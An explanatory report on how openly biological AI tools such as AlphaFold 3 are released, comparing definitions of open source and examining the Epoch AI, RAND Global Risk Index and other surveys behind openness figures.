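# Surveys of how openly biological AI tools are released

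## What does it mean to release a biological AI tool openly?

Biological AI tools are computer models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences, to predict, analyse or design molecules, sequences or organisms. AlphaFold 2, a well-known example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, the chain of chemical units that makes up the protein. Design tools start with a job, such as breaking down grease in cold water, and propose sequences for an enzyme that might do it. Since 2025 a few research organisations have catalogued hundreds of biological AI tools and recorded how their developers released them, partly because biosecurity researchers worry that someone could misuse a minority of them. The organisations' figures are hard to interpret without knowing which parts of a tool a developer can release and what people mean by "open".

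These models are usually smaller than chatbots and cheaper to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, found that most of the biological models in its 2026 database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Even the largest training runs specific to biology use roughly a hundredth of the computation that goes into a frontier model. The gap in cost can be wider. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of RoseTTAFold, a popular structure predictor with 130 million parameters. Training it took eight graphics processors four weeks, which would have cost about US$10,000 at the cloud prices of the time. Training GPT-4, then the leading chatbot model, reportedly cost about US$63 million.

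Biological AI models are cheap to train, so many people can train them. According to Epoch AI, universities produce the great majority of the publicly documented models, though it has little information about what drug companies build in-house. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes a field of many research groups that readily share their work and are spread over several jurisdictions, whereas a handful of technology companies make the leading chatbots.

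### The parts of a release

A developer can release the parts of a model separately, and each part gives users something different. Developers usually release at least a paper, which lets readers judge the method and the reported results. The paper may include pseudocode, an outline of the program that a computer cannot run directly. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 as a paper with pseudocode in May 2024. In an open letter that month, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues estimated that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months, and doubted that anyone could then fully validate the results.

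Working code is either inference code, which runs a finished model, or training code, which produces a model from data. Neither contains what the model has learned, which is stored in the weights (most of the parameters mentioned above). Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, say that the code alone may be enough to judge a developer's contribution, for instance in peer review. The weights and the code together make up the trained model. Anyone who has both, along with the skill and hardware to use them, can run the model privately, fine-tune it (train it further on new data), remove safeguards that the developer built in, and pass on copies, all without the developer's knowledge.

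Training data matters more for biological AI tools than for chatbots. With the data and the training code, a competent user can build a model of equivalent performance even if the developer withholds the weights. Carter and Butchello accept that publishing code and data without weights can be an effective way to manage access if the computing needed for training is prohibitively expensive. That is true of frontier chatbots, but the computing for a model the size of RoseTTAFold costs about ten thousand dollars, so withholding its weights probably does little more than delay others from reproducing it. Private data is a stronger barrier because, unlike computing, it can't be rented from a cloud provider.

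A developer can also keep a model on its own servers and let people send it requests. Users can do this through a web interface in their browser or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs submit requests in bulk. In both cases, the developer can see the requests, cap them, refuse some of them, or switch the service off. AlphaFold 3's web server allowed ten predictions a day and would not model new drug-like molecules, although Wankowicz and colleagues pointed out that this ability was one of the paper's central claims. Carter and Butchello suggest less restrictive controls, such as monitoring the number and pattern of a user's queries and running extra checks on the heaviest users. Some APIs also let users fine-tune a model without exposing its weights.

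Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, note that a downloaded model offers autonomy and privacy that access through someone else's service, such as an API, does not guarantee. A drug company, for example, may well hesitate to send unpublished molecules to another firm's server. But an API can reach people a download would not, because they need no hardware of their own and much less technical skill. Carter and Butchello therefore treat "openness" and "accessibility" as separate properties.

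Under gated access, which falls between server access and free download, users must register, accept terms or win approval before they get the model. To request the weights of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, for example, applicants give an organisational email address and name a non-commercial organisation they belong to, with a website that confirms it exists. The company grants access at its sole discretion. Recipients may share the weights only inside their organisation, and each file carries an identifier specific to the request, which should help the company trace a leaked copy. The developer therefore knows who received the model and has terms to enforce against them, but can no longer see how they use it. Developers can also combine these routes. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and has published a smaller version for academic research.

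A licence sets out what recipients may legally do with the released material. The permissive MIT licence, for example, lets anyone use, change and redistribute software so long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Other licences forbid commercial use. A licence can't physically stop people from breaking its terms, though, and enforcement can fail. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on general-purpose AI, gives the example of Meta's downloadable models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited such use.

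### One model, five releases

People use "open source" for several combinations of these parts, and usage in biology is loose. Moulange and colleagues use it to mean that the developer has freely published the weights and accompanying code online, typically under an open-source licence. Halstead uses it similarly, for tools that users can download, modify and run. Carter and Butchello report a stricter sense, common among model developers in the life sciences, in which a model is fully "open source" only if its code, weights and training data are all public.

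The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI in October 2024 that requires more in most respects. It starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it. To grant these freedoms, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Even the weights alone can be called "open source" only if the developer also supplies this code and data information. Weights that are free to download but come without them are only "open weights".

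An invented example shows how much these usages differ. Suppose a university group trains Coldwash, a 200-million-parameter model that designs grease-digesting enzymes for cold-water detergents.

In its first release, the group publishes only a paper. Other scientists can criticize the method or spend months rebuilding it. In the second, the group adds a web page that returns twenty designs a day. A detergent chemist who cannot program can now make some use of Coldwash, but a rival group still cannot test it on the thousands of cases that a proper comparison might need. The third release is an API for registered users, which makes large tests possible if the group permits them. None of the definitions above counts these three releases as open source, although the API may serve more people than a download would.

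In the fourth release, the group posts the inference code under a non-commercial licence and sends the weights to academics who fill in a form. This doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, because users must ask permission and may not use the model for any purpose they like. It also fails the loose biological definition, because the model is not "freely published". Yet when Google DeepMind did almost exactly this with AlphaFold 3 in November 2024, Nature's newsletter reported it under the title *AlphaFold3 is now open source*. Human Progress ran an excerpt from the longer news story under a more accurate title, *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

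In the fifth release, which everyone calls open, the group publishes the paper, all the code, the weights and the training data, each under permissive terms.

| Release of Coldwash | Likely database tags | Open source as "code and weights" | Open source as "code, weights and data" | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Unreleased | No | No | No |
| Web page | Web interface | No | No | No |
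| API | API access | No | No | No |
| Public code, gated weights | Open inference code | No, though newspapers may say yes | No | No |
| Everything public | Open inference code, training code, weights and data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tags in the second column are Epoch AI's, and a model can have several. Each tag refers to one part or one route of access, which avoids most of the ambiguity. However, Epoch AI's instructions to the language model that filled in its database use "Open source" in yet another sense, to mean that the training code is public, whether or not the weights are available.

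The Open Source Initiative's definition is not always the most demanding in the table. Suppose the group publishes the weights and inference code of Coldwash but keeps the training code and says little about its data. Most biologists would call the model open source, but the Open Source Initiative would not. If the group instead publishes all its code and weights, but a detergent company owns part of the training data and will not release it, Coldwash can still satisfy the Open Source Initiative as long as the group describes that data fully, because the definition allows for data that a developer cannot share. The model would then fail the fuller biological usage, which requires the data itself. Paris and colleagues record that critics have attacked the Initiative's definition on this point, and they find no clear consensus on what openness in AI means.

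*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) deals with the problem by separating "completeness" from "openness". Completeness is how many of 17 listed parts a developer has released, and openness is whether each part has a licence free of restrictions. The framework sorts releases into three classes. The lowest, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights and some documentation. Open Tooling adds the training, inference and evaluation code. Open Science adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, and weights saved at intermediate stages of training, so even the fifth release of Coldwash would miss the top class if the group had discarded those intermediate weights. A restrictive licence on any required part disqualifies a release from that class, and the fourth release belongs to no class. White and colleagues call such software "source available",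 meaning that people can read the code but lack the full freedom to use it. The scheme is fussy, but applying it would have prevented the AlphaFold 3 headline.

### The case for openness and the problem of recall

Scientists want the parts so they can check published work and build on it. Roland Dunbrack, who signed the letter by Wankowicz and colleagues, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. According to the same letter, the open code of AlphaFold 2 led to a series of later methods for designing proteins and predicting how they assemble. About one in five models in Epoch AI's 2026 database is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, which spares a group much of the cost of starting from scratch. Companies benefit too. Five drug companies worked together to train OpenFold3, a model in the style of AlphaFold 3, on their proprietary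 data without revealing that data to one another, as Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported.

Biosecurity researchers mostly accept all this, but they worry that publication cannot be undone. Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, deleting the original file does not affect their copies. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for the research institute RAND Europe, says that openly released tools "cannot be recalled or effectively restricted", and Carter and Butchello expect that some version of a fully shared model will always be available. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in a model behind an API, the developer can quickly block the relevant requests, whereas a developer who has made the weights public can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch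 to it.

Releasing too little is therefore easier to correct than releasing too much. Google DeepMind began with a restricted server and, after criticism, released code and gated weights six months later. A developer who begins with public weights cannot restrict them afterward. This is a reason for caution with a tool whose abilities nobody has examined, but it is little help in judging how many tools need that caution. Halstead thinks that most biological tools present limited risks. Carter and Butchello sort tools into four levels of risk. They would let developers release everything to everyone at the lowest level and ask for progressively better evidence about the user at higher levels. People disagree about whether governments or funders should require anything like this.

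Restricting access to a tool costs money, which is a problem in a field that grew out of academia. Posting a file is nearly free, but controlling who can use it means paying for servers and legal advice and finding someone to check applicants. National laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they could manage this, but a university group with high staff turnover may struggle to keep even a simple registration page running. The checks also tend to favour researchers at established, well-resourced institutions over those at newer ones, particularly in the Global South.

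## Who has counted these tools, and how?

Most of the figures quoted about the release of biological AI tools come from three surveys. In January 2025, Epoch AI announced a database of over 360 models. Later that year, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, published their Global Risk Index. They had found over 1,000 tools and scored 57 of them. In April 2026, Epoch AI released a second database, with 1,196 models. The teams wanted to know different things, so they looked for different tools and recorded different details.

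### A database about computing power

Much of Epoch AI's research concerns how much computation developers use to train AI models, and its 2025 count grew out of that work. The count is part of a larger database of machine learning models of every kind. In *Announcing Our Expanded Biology AI Coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov say they prioritized recent models at the frontier of "capability, scale, or scientific impact". They mainly wanted to see whether biologists were making their models bigger and training them on more data, but they also recorded safeguards against misuse. A grant from Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder of biosecurity work, paid for the data collection.

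Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* requires that an included model have reliable documentation, learn from data, and have actually been trained. The training data must be biological, which covers sequences, molecular structures, measured properties of proteins, and data about cells, including images. This rule is broad enough to include a model that sorts microscope pictures of cells but designs nothing.

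The staff found most of the models by reviewing the literature, then added well-known industry models and others that contributors suggested. They aimed to cover historically important models and the significant releases of 2023 and 2024, but expected to have missed some important ones. Because the 2025 count covers a hand-picked set of prominent models, its percentages may not hold for the many obscure ones.

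The documentation illustrates how Epoch AI estimated training computation with the example of DNABERT, a model trained on human DNA. Its developers reported a training run of about 25 days on eight graphics processors. Epoch AI assumed that training used 30% of each processor's top speed of 2.7 × 10¹³ operations a second, which gives about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. The staff made a second estimate from the model's design, using the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each unit of text. With 110 million parameters and about 123 billion units, this gives 8.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. They recorded the geometric mean of the two estimates, about 1.1 × 10²⁰.

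By June 2025 the database had grown to 368 models, 147 of them with a compute estimate. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to a survey of 375 tools, which is probably the same database at a later date.) The staff had classified the developers of 355 models as academic, industrial or mixed, where mixed means at least 30% of the authors came from each side. They had recorded much less about release, filling in the field for access to weights for only 87 models and the field for training code for only 62.

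A blank in those fields probably means that nobody had recorded the answer, not that the developer kept the model private, since "Unreleased" is one of the permitted entries. Any figure for open weights calculated from this version of the database is therefore based on less than a quarter of the models. The weights field usefully separates weights that anyone may use for anything from weights with a non-commercial or other restriction. However, the documentation repeats the definitions of the weights categories under the training code field, apparently by mistake.

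Anyone can download the main database, which Epoch AI updates daily. Details of safeguards are available only on request, to protect sensitive information about how the safeguards work.

### From a thousand tools to 57

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience created the Global Risk Index out of concern about misuse. They wanted an overview of the most advanced tools and a repeatable way to judge which needed deeper testing. According to Zakaria, they first defined eight categories of tool. Four cover the design of proteins, small biomolecules, genomes, and viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells). Two cover predicting the properties of pathogens and how pathogens interact with their hosts. The seventh covers immune system modelling and vaccine design, and the eighth covers the design, simulation and automation of experiments.

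The team then looked for tools in each category. A literature search found 890, experts suggested 196 more, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. The team shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities, then cut those to a "minimal set" of 57, chosen to include a range of tasks within each category, different types of tool and architecture, and various capabilities relevant to misuse.

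This was a reasonable way to choose tools for close study, but it limits what we can conclude from the percentages. The 57 tools are neither a random sample of the 1,131 nor simply the most capable ones. A category with few tools may make up a larger share of the 57 than of the field. Because the set is small, a single tool can also shift a percentage by almost two points.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), gives the larger total as 1,107 tools instead of 1,131. It must be describing the same study, because its 76 countries and 57 assessed tools match Zakaria's presentation. The team may have removed duplicates from one version or added late finds to the other, but neither source explains the difference. "Over 1,000" is accurate either way, and the 24-tool difference matters little because the team scored only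 the 57.

For its overview, the team recorded when each tool came out and where its developers were based. It scored the finalists on what they could contribute to misuse, how mature they were, and how available they were. The public account does not name the finalists. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) takes this to be a deliberate precaution. That is surely right, since a list of worrying tools with notes on how to get them would be useful to people seeking to misuse them. But it also means outsiders can't check the ratings or find out how many of the 57 finalists also appear in Epoch AI's databases.

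The index was public by October 2025, when the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* reproduced its chart of the growing number of tools. Zakaria's presentation doesn't say who paid for the index.

### From 34,000 papers to 1,196 models

Sentinel Bio commissioned the 2026 Epoch count to cover more kinds of model and to include models released since September 2024. This database puts less emphasis on computation, because Epoch AI argues that the availability and quality of data probably constrain biological AI more than computing does. Epoch's staff chose the database's fields mainly to record safeguards and to show which models developers had built from others. They also stopped picking most of the models by hand and used language models to read the literature instead.

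They began by adapting the categories of the Global Risk Index. They merged the two categories about pathogens into one and replaced experimental automation with two kinds of AI agent, one that can operate biological tools and one that does desk research such as literature reviews. They also added a category for general-purpose models, which made nine in all. This last category includes both models trained broadly on biological data, such as the genome model Evo 2, and frontier LLMs, the leading general-purpose language models behind products like Claude and GPT. Frontier LLMs differ from the rest of the database in almost every way that matters here, but each one is labeled, so users can filter them out.

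The staff searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which index academic papers across many fields, and ChemRxiv, a server where chemists post papers before peer review. The Semantic Scholar queries combined a biological task, such as "protein design" or "protein folding", with a method, such as "deep learning" or "neural network". After removing duplicates, the staff had roughly 34,000 candidate papers. They also added the notable models they already knew about, because they wanted to include every notable model but only a broad selection of the others.

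The staff used GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to label each paper "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" based on whether its title and abstract described training a model in one of the categories. They kept the "Maybe" papers because they judged that losing a relevant paper at this stage was worse than having to screen an irrelevant one again.

Software collected the full texts of the remaining papers, using the bulk archives of two preprint servers where possible, but failed to get 643. The staff downloaded 478 of those by hand and excluded the other 165, which they would have had to buy individually. A language model then repeated the screening on the full texts.

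The 165 paywalled papers left out had already passed the first screen, so omitting them matters more than their small share of the 34,000 would suggest. If all of them had passed the second screen and each had described one model, the database would be about 14% larger. The real loss is probably smaller, since some would have failed. Leaving them out could still make the field look slightly more open than it is, if researchers who publish behind paywalls also share less of their code.

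Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, then extracted details from the remaining papers. It made separate passes for the general details, the safeguards and the categories, and had to support its answers with exact quotations from the paper. Epoch AI told it to list every distinct model in a paper, including unnamed models and official variants, so a paper that presents a small and a large version of one design should produce two entries. The figure of 1,196 therefore counts models, and the number of research projects behind them must be lower.

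Under the quotation rule, Gemini could tag a model as having open weights only if the paper explicitly mentioned them, and it needed similar evidence to tag a model as unreleased. Otherwise it left the field blank. The automated entries therefore describe what researchers wrote in their papers. They would omit weights posted six months after publication, and they might include code that a group announced but never released.

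The finished database has a tag for open inference code, which is the most common form of openness that Epoch AI reports. But the published instructions to Gemini don't include that tag. Their only tag for code is "Open source", which refers to training code. The staff may have separated the two kinds of code later, but the published method doesn't include such a step.

The staff designated 72 models as notable, and a researcher then read the paper for each one and verified or corrected every field by hand. A model could qualify as notable if it had well-known creators, a paper in *Nature* or *Science*, more than 100 citations, or more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users give stars to projects they like. The staff also used some discretion in choosing models.

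The other 1,124 entries rely on AI annotation alone, except that a person checked every safeguard Gemini flagged. This should have removed safeguards flagged by mistake, but it could not find any that Gemini missed, so the safeguard count is more likely to be too low than too high. Epoch AI gives no error rate for the automated entries. It could presumably estimate one by comparing Gemini's original answers for the 72 notable models with the corrected versions, though notable models may have clearer papers than most.

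Some categories also got more attention than others. Gemini's instructions mark pathogen property prediction and research agents as high priorities, and include a warning not to miss models that predict pathogen properties. That makes sense for a biosecurity survey, but it is a reason not to read too much into small differences in category size.

The result is two linked tables. The table of models gives each one's category, release date, accessibility tags, training data and size, and the existing model it was fine-tuned from, if any. The table of papers gives authors, organisations and citations. Epoch AI could link only 865 models, about 72%, to an organisation. Neither table has a column for the licence, so they don't record the 2025 count's distinction between unrestricted and non-commercial weights, except perhaps in the free-text notes. As before, the public version leaves out information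 about safeguards, which researchers with a legitimate interest can request.

Manlangit and colleagues' use of the data at a hackathon in April 2026 shows how the categories can mislead. They wanted a public substitute for the Global Risk Index's unnamed finalists, so they took the 361 models that Epoch AI had filed under protein engineering. This left out the ESM family, some of the most influential protein models, because Epoch AI counts them as general-purpose. ProteinMPNN, a popular protein design tool, was missing from the data entirely. Its 2022 release falls outside the period of the 2026 count, but that doesn't explain why the 2025 count also omits it.

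### Smaller lists and a planned observatory

Volunteers have also made lists, for more practical reasons. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces a spreadsheet for developers who know that their tool could be misused and aren't sure what to say about it. The spreadsheet collects around 10 to 20 examples of what other developers have said or done, with their exact wording. The volunteers searched for public statements, journal articles and company practices, then tagged each tool by how people use it, whether it is behind a paywall and how the developer manages access. Eight more tags cover biosecurity actions, such as consulting experts, filtering the training data or testing for dangerous abilities before release.

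Since the repository consists of tools whose developers addressed biosecurity, it can't show how common it is for developers to do so. It may also go out of date quickly. According to the post, the repository listed AlphaFold 3, as of July 2025, as a tool on a secure server that requires users to log in, though the code and gated weights had been available for about eight months by then.

One person maintains *Biological Foundation Models*, an online index for researchers who need to choose a tool. It had 323 entries in June 2026, although some are resources such as benchmarks. Each entry lists the data type, year, inputs and outputs, some uses, and an access tag. The maintainer calls the access tags "best-effort" and advises readers to verify the licence before any commercial use. The index has no field for safeguards. Its coverage is wider than the Global Risk Index's in some areas, with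 sections on tissue slides and cell images, and it includes ProteinMPNN.

All these lists go out of date. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes the Global Risk Index team's plan for a platform that would keep assessing new tools as they appear. Eventually, software would search the web for them, and a language model trained for the subject would read their technical descriptions to do a first screening. Human experts would review the tools it flagged. The public would see summaries and charts on a website, while trusted government users would get the detailed assessments.

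RAND also plans a calculator for developers. They would enter their model's characteristics and release plans, and receive a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result would not be a safety certificate. The observatory does not seem to have launched yet, since RAND still described it as in development in August 2026.

### How independent are the counts?

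The three main surveys have a good deal in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI produced both the 2025 and 2026 counts, and the second continues the first. Sentinel Bio funded both databases, and David Atanasov worked on both. Nothing suggests that Sentinel Bio influenced the results, but a funder with an interest in biosecurity helps to determine what people measure. For instance, both databases record safeguards against misuse, but neither records how much good a tool has done.

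The 2026 count also depends on the Global Risk Index. Epoch AI took categories and its first search terms from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, then modified the terms to find more papers. It says that there are eight sets of queries for Semantic Scholar, but it prints nine. Eight of them match the eight categories of the Global Risk Index one for one, including experimental automation, which Epoch AI otherwise dropped. The ninth is for research agents. None is specifically for general-purpose biological models, so Epoch AI relied on its other searches and on what its staff already knew to find them. The volunteers also adapted their repository's types of tool partly from the Global Risk Index.

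Surveys that search for tools using the same categories will tend to miss similar ones. For example, a model that analyzes tissue slides has no obvious place among the eight categories, so a search based on them would probably miss it. Such omissions may not matter much for biosecurity, but they matter more for claims about biological AI as a whole, where agreement between two such surveys is weaker evidence than it appears.

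The surveys still differ considerably. Most of the models in the 2026 count came out too late to be included in the January 2025 announcement, and Epoch AI found them by a different method. A pattern that appears in both databases has at least persisted from one group of models to the next. But the totals can't be added together, because the periods overlap and a tool from late 2024 could be in all three surveys.

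| Inventory | Size | Funder | Period | Selection | Information on release and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Epoch count | Over 360 models; 368 by June 2025 | Sentinel Bio | Historically important models, plus major releases of 2023 and 2024 | Staff choice, mostly from a literature review | Access to weights and training code, with many blanks; safeguards on request |
| Global Risk Index | Over 1,000 tools found, 57 scored | Not named by Zakaria | At least 2019 to 2024 | Literature search, expert suggestions and targeted search, then a balanced shortlist | Availability and potential for misuse; finalists unnamed |
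| 2026 Epoch count | 1,196 models | Sentinel Bio | Since about September 2024 | AI screening of about 34,000 papers, plus known notable models | Tags for code, weights, data and access; safeguards on request |
| Biosecurity Statements Repository | Around 10 to 20 examples | None named | Up to July 2025 | Volunteers' search for developers' statements and practices | Access, paywall and eight kinds of biosecurity action |
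| *Biological Foundation Models* | 323 models and resources | None named | Up to June 2026 | One maintainer's choice | Best-effort access tag; nothing on safeguards |

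## How many tools are openly released?

Of the three main surveys, only Epoch AI's 2026 count has openness figures for biological AI as a whole. According to Epoch AI, developers have published inference code for 58% of the 1,196 models, but weights for only 23%. Epoch AI reports only percentages, so the counts below are those percentages multiplied by 1,196. Rounding could put each count off by up to six.

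| What is public | Share of models | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | 58% | 694 |
| Training data | 46% | 550 |
| Training code | 28% | 335 |
| Weights | 23% | 275 |
| API access only | 3.8% | 45 |

Epoch AI says that most models share their code and data, which slightly overstates the 46% it found. The data figure is also hard to interpret because many developers train on public databases that they did not make. The Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, was used to train 159 models, and UniProt, a catalogue of protein sequences, was used to train 93. If a developer names one of these databases, other researchers know where the data came from, but not necessarily which records the developer used. Epoch AI doesn't explain whether naming a public database was enough for a model to count as sharing its data.

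The API figure includes frontier LLMs, most of which companies offer only through their own servers. Epoch AI's percentages for safeguards imply that the database has about 22 frontier LLMs. If nearly all of them are among the 45 API-only models, about 2% of the specialised biological tools are available only through an API.

### Overlapping tags

A model can have several tags, so the shares overlap, and the first four alone add up to 155%. A model whose developers published everything would appear in all four of those rows.

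No row shows how many models are "fully open", a term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves for models whose weights, data and code anyone can download and use without restriction. Epoch AI does not report how many models have all four tags, but someone could count them from the database, which lists each model's tags. At most about 275 models (23%) can have all four, because only that many have public weights. The published percentages would also be possible if no model had all four.

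Some of the models counted in that maximum would still not meet the definition of fully open, because the 2026 count doesn't record licences. BLOOM, the safety report's example, is a language model that would get all four tags but isn't fully open. Its weights, data and code can all be downloaded, but the licence restricts how people may use them.

In healthcare, a neighbouring field, *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, Abioye and colleagues, 2025) scored 45 models against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. All but two had released at least some weights, publicly or with restricted access, but none clearly met the definition. HuatuoGPT-II, a Chinese medical chatbot, came closest. Its developers published the weights, training code and training data, but they had built it on other developers' models, which have their own terms. Many of the 45 are large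 language models or derived from them, and small academic tools may well be more open.

### Why 23% is probably too low

The tags seem to miss some public weights and training code. Those two tags would cover only 51% of the database even if no model had both, while the tag for public inference code covers 58%. At least 7% of the models, or about 80, are therefore tagged as having public code for running the model, but neither the weights it needs nor the code to train them. A developer might do this on purpose, as Google DeepMind did when it published AlphaFold 3's inference code but required people to request the weights through a form. It seems unlikely that so many developers did. In many of these cases, the missing parts were probably in the same online folder as the inference code, and the paper didn't mention them.

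The method would miss such cases because Gemini, the language model used to read the papers, recorded only what they stated explicitly. The published method doesn't include checking the code repositories, even for the 72 notable models.

A tool's classification therefore depends heavily on how its paper is worded. In *Genos*, which presents a model of the human genome, Lin, Xie and colleagues state explicitly that they have released the pretrained weights and inference code, and name three sites that host them. Gemini could easily have identified that release from the text. A group that wrote only "our code is available on GitHub" would not be counted as releasing weights, even if the weights were in the same repository. According to *EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2025*, an overview of a major public provider of biological data, researchers who share their models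 at all use code repositories or general AI platforms such as Hugging Face, none of which the survey searched.

*Virtual cells*, a review of computer models of cells, warns that a model's code may be released without its weights. The reviewers checked their cited online resources on 3 September 2026 and again eight days later, because repositories change quickly. Epoch AI didn't do the same for its 1,196 models, presumably because it would have taken a great deal of work.

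Surveys can also miss releases because of timing. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) includes a standard checklist from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The researchers answer "No" to the question of whether the paper provides open access to its data and code, and explain that they will release both upon acceptance. This paper came out too late for the 2026 count, but the practice is fairly common, and Alkaeed and colleagues make a similar promise. A survey based on the first version of such a paper will miss any later release.

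Epoch AI calculated the 23% figure from all 1,196 models, including those whose papers never mention weights. A model therefore counts as not open whether its developer refused to share the weights or forgot to mention them. If half the papers didn't mention weights, for example, 23% of all the models would be 46% of the models with any information about weights. Epoch AI does not report how many entries are blank or how many are tagged "Unreleased".

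The two figures for code are also harder to trace than the others, because Epoch AI's published instructions to Gemini have only one tag for code. The tags for weights and data are the same in the instructions and the report.

Leaving out the 165 paywalled papers, by contrast, probably makes the field look more open than it is. If each paper described one eligible model and none of their developers shared anything, the share of models with public weights would fall from 23% to 20%, and the share with public inference code from 58% to 51%. That is the worst case, since a group can publish in a subscription journal and still post its code for free.

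### What an audit of repositories found

A much smaller study did check the repositories. In *Critical Artifacts Improve Reproducibility of Protein–Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Models on CASF-2016*, Eaves, Needs and Woldring (2026) audited 50 models that predict how tightly a small molecule, such as a drug, binds to a protein. They searched Google Scholar for models published between 2021 and 2024 whose developers had reported results on CASF-2016, a standard test of 285 protein–molecule pairs. They included models whether or not the developers had shared anything. For each model, they checked the paper, its supplementary files and any linked repositories.

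| | Binding predictors audited by Eaves and colleagues | 2026 Epoch count |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | 38 of 50 (76%) | 58% |
| Training code | 37 of 50 (74%) | 28% |
| Weights | 23 of 50 (46%) | 23% |

The audited models had public weights twice as often as the models in Epoch AI's database. Because the audit covered only 50 models, the underlying rate for such predictors could be anywhere from about 33% to 60%, but even 33% is well above the 23% in Epoch AI's database. The difference is larger for training code. In the audit, developers published training code almost as often as inference code, but in the 2026 count they appear to do so only half as often. When a paper says "code is available", readers can't tell which kind, so Epoch AI's figure for training code may be even less reliable than its figure for weights.

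If all 1,196 of Epoch AI's models shared weights at the same rate as the binding predictors in the audit, about 550 would have public weights. A more cautious method is to multiply Epoch AI's share for inference code by the audit's ratio of weights to inference code, 23 to 38. That gives 35%, or about 420 models. Binding predictors are only one kind of tool, and the audited ones are older than the models in the 2026 count, so neither estimate is very reliable. Still, the true share seems more likely to be between a third and a half than 23%.

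However, a low figure can mean that most researchers in a field really do keep their model weights to themselves. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* covers 268 studies, 113 of which used deep learning, the family of methods behind most biological AI tools. Only 13 of those 113 (11.5%) had made their models available, and 25 had shared training code. When one group said that its trained networks were available on request, the survey's researchers wrote to ask, learned that they would have to sign a restrictive agreement, and counted the model as unavailable. Radiologists work with patients' scans, which gives them a reason for caution that someone modelling published protein structures doesn't have.

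In both the audit and the 2026 count, weights were the part developers shared least often. Eaves and colleagues found that 27 of the 50 groups had not released theirs. Anyone who wanted to use one of those models would have to retrain it. The auditors say this is often infeasible because the papers omit settings, do not explain how the data was divided, or describe training that costs too much to repeat.

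Public weights did not guarantee a working tool. Only 17 of the 50 models came with everything the auditors considered necessary: weights, inference code, training code, code for preparing the input data, and a licence. The auditors ran all 17 on CASF-2016 and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength, where 1 would be perfect. They counted nine of the published results as reproduced because the published correlation fell within the 95% confidence interval of their own.

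The other eight failed for mundane reasons. TopoFormer, for instance, had a reported correlation of 0.881 using ten models together, but its developers published the weights of only three, which reached 0.717. ET-Score's code contained a division by zero, and after the auditors fixed it, the correlation was 0.385 instead of the published 0.827. One researcher did all the reruns, and the original developers might have gotten better results. All 17 models would still count as having open weights and open code in any of the surveys.

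### Why another list arrives at 71%

*Biological Foundation Models*, the online index that one person maintains for researchers, gives a very different impression. In June 2026 it listed 228 of its 323 entries (71%) as having open code and weights, 62 as having "gated / hub weights", and 5 as available only through a website or API. The other 28 are in none of these groups, and some of them are probably benchmarks and other resources that have no weights to release.

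The difference between 71% and 23% comes partly from definitions. The maintainer tagged tools by whether people can get them now, whereas Epoch AI tagged them by what the developers wrote when they published. Weights that appeared a year after the paper would count in the index but not in the database. The index's middle group also combines weights that require approval with weights hosted on a hub such as Hugging Face, and many of the hosted weights may be free for anyone to download. If all 62 were, the share with public weights would be 90%.

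The choice of which tools to include probably matters more. According to its heading, the index is meant to give a fast answer on whether each tool is "accessible today", so its maintainer has little reason to include a model that nobody can obtain. The index also recommends older tools such as AlphaFold 2, ESM-2 and ProteinMPNN, which became well known partly because people could download them. Epoch AI, by contrast, included obscure recent models, even unnamed ones.

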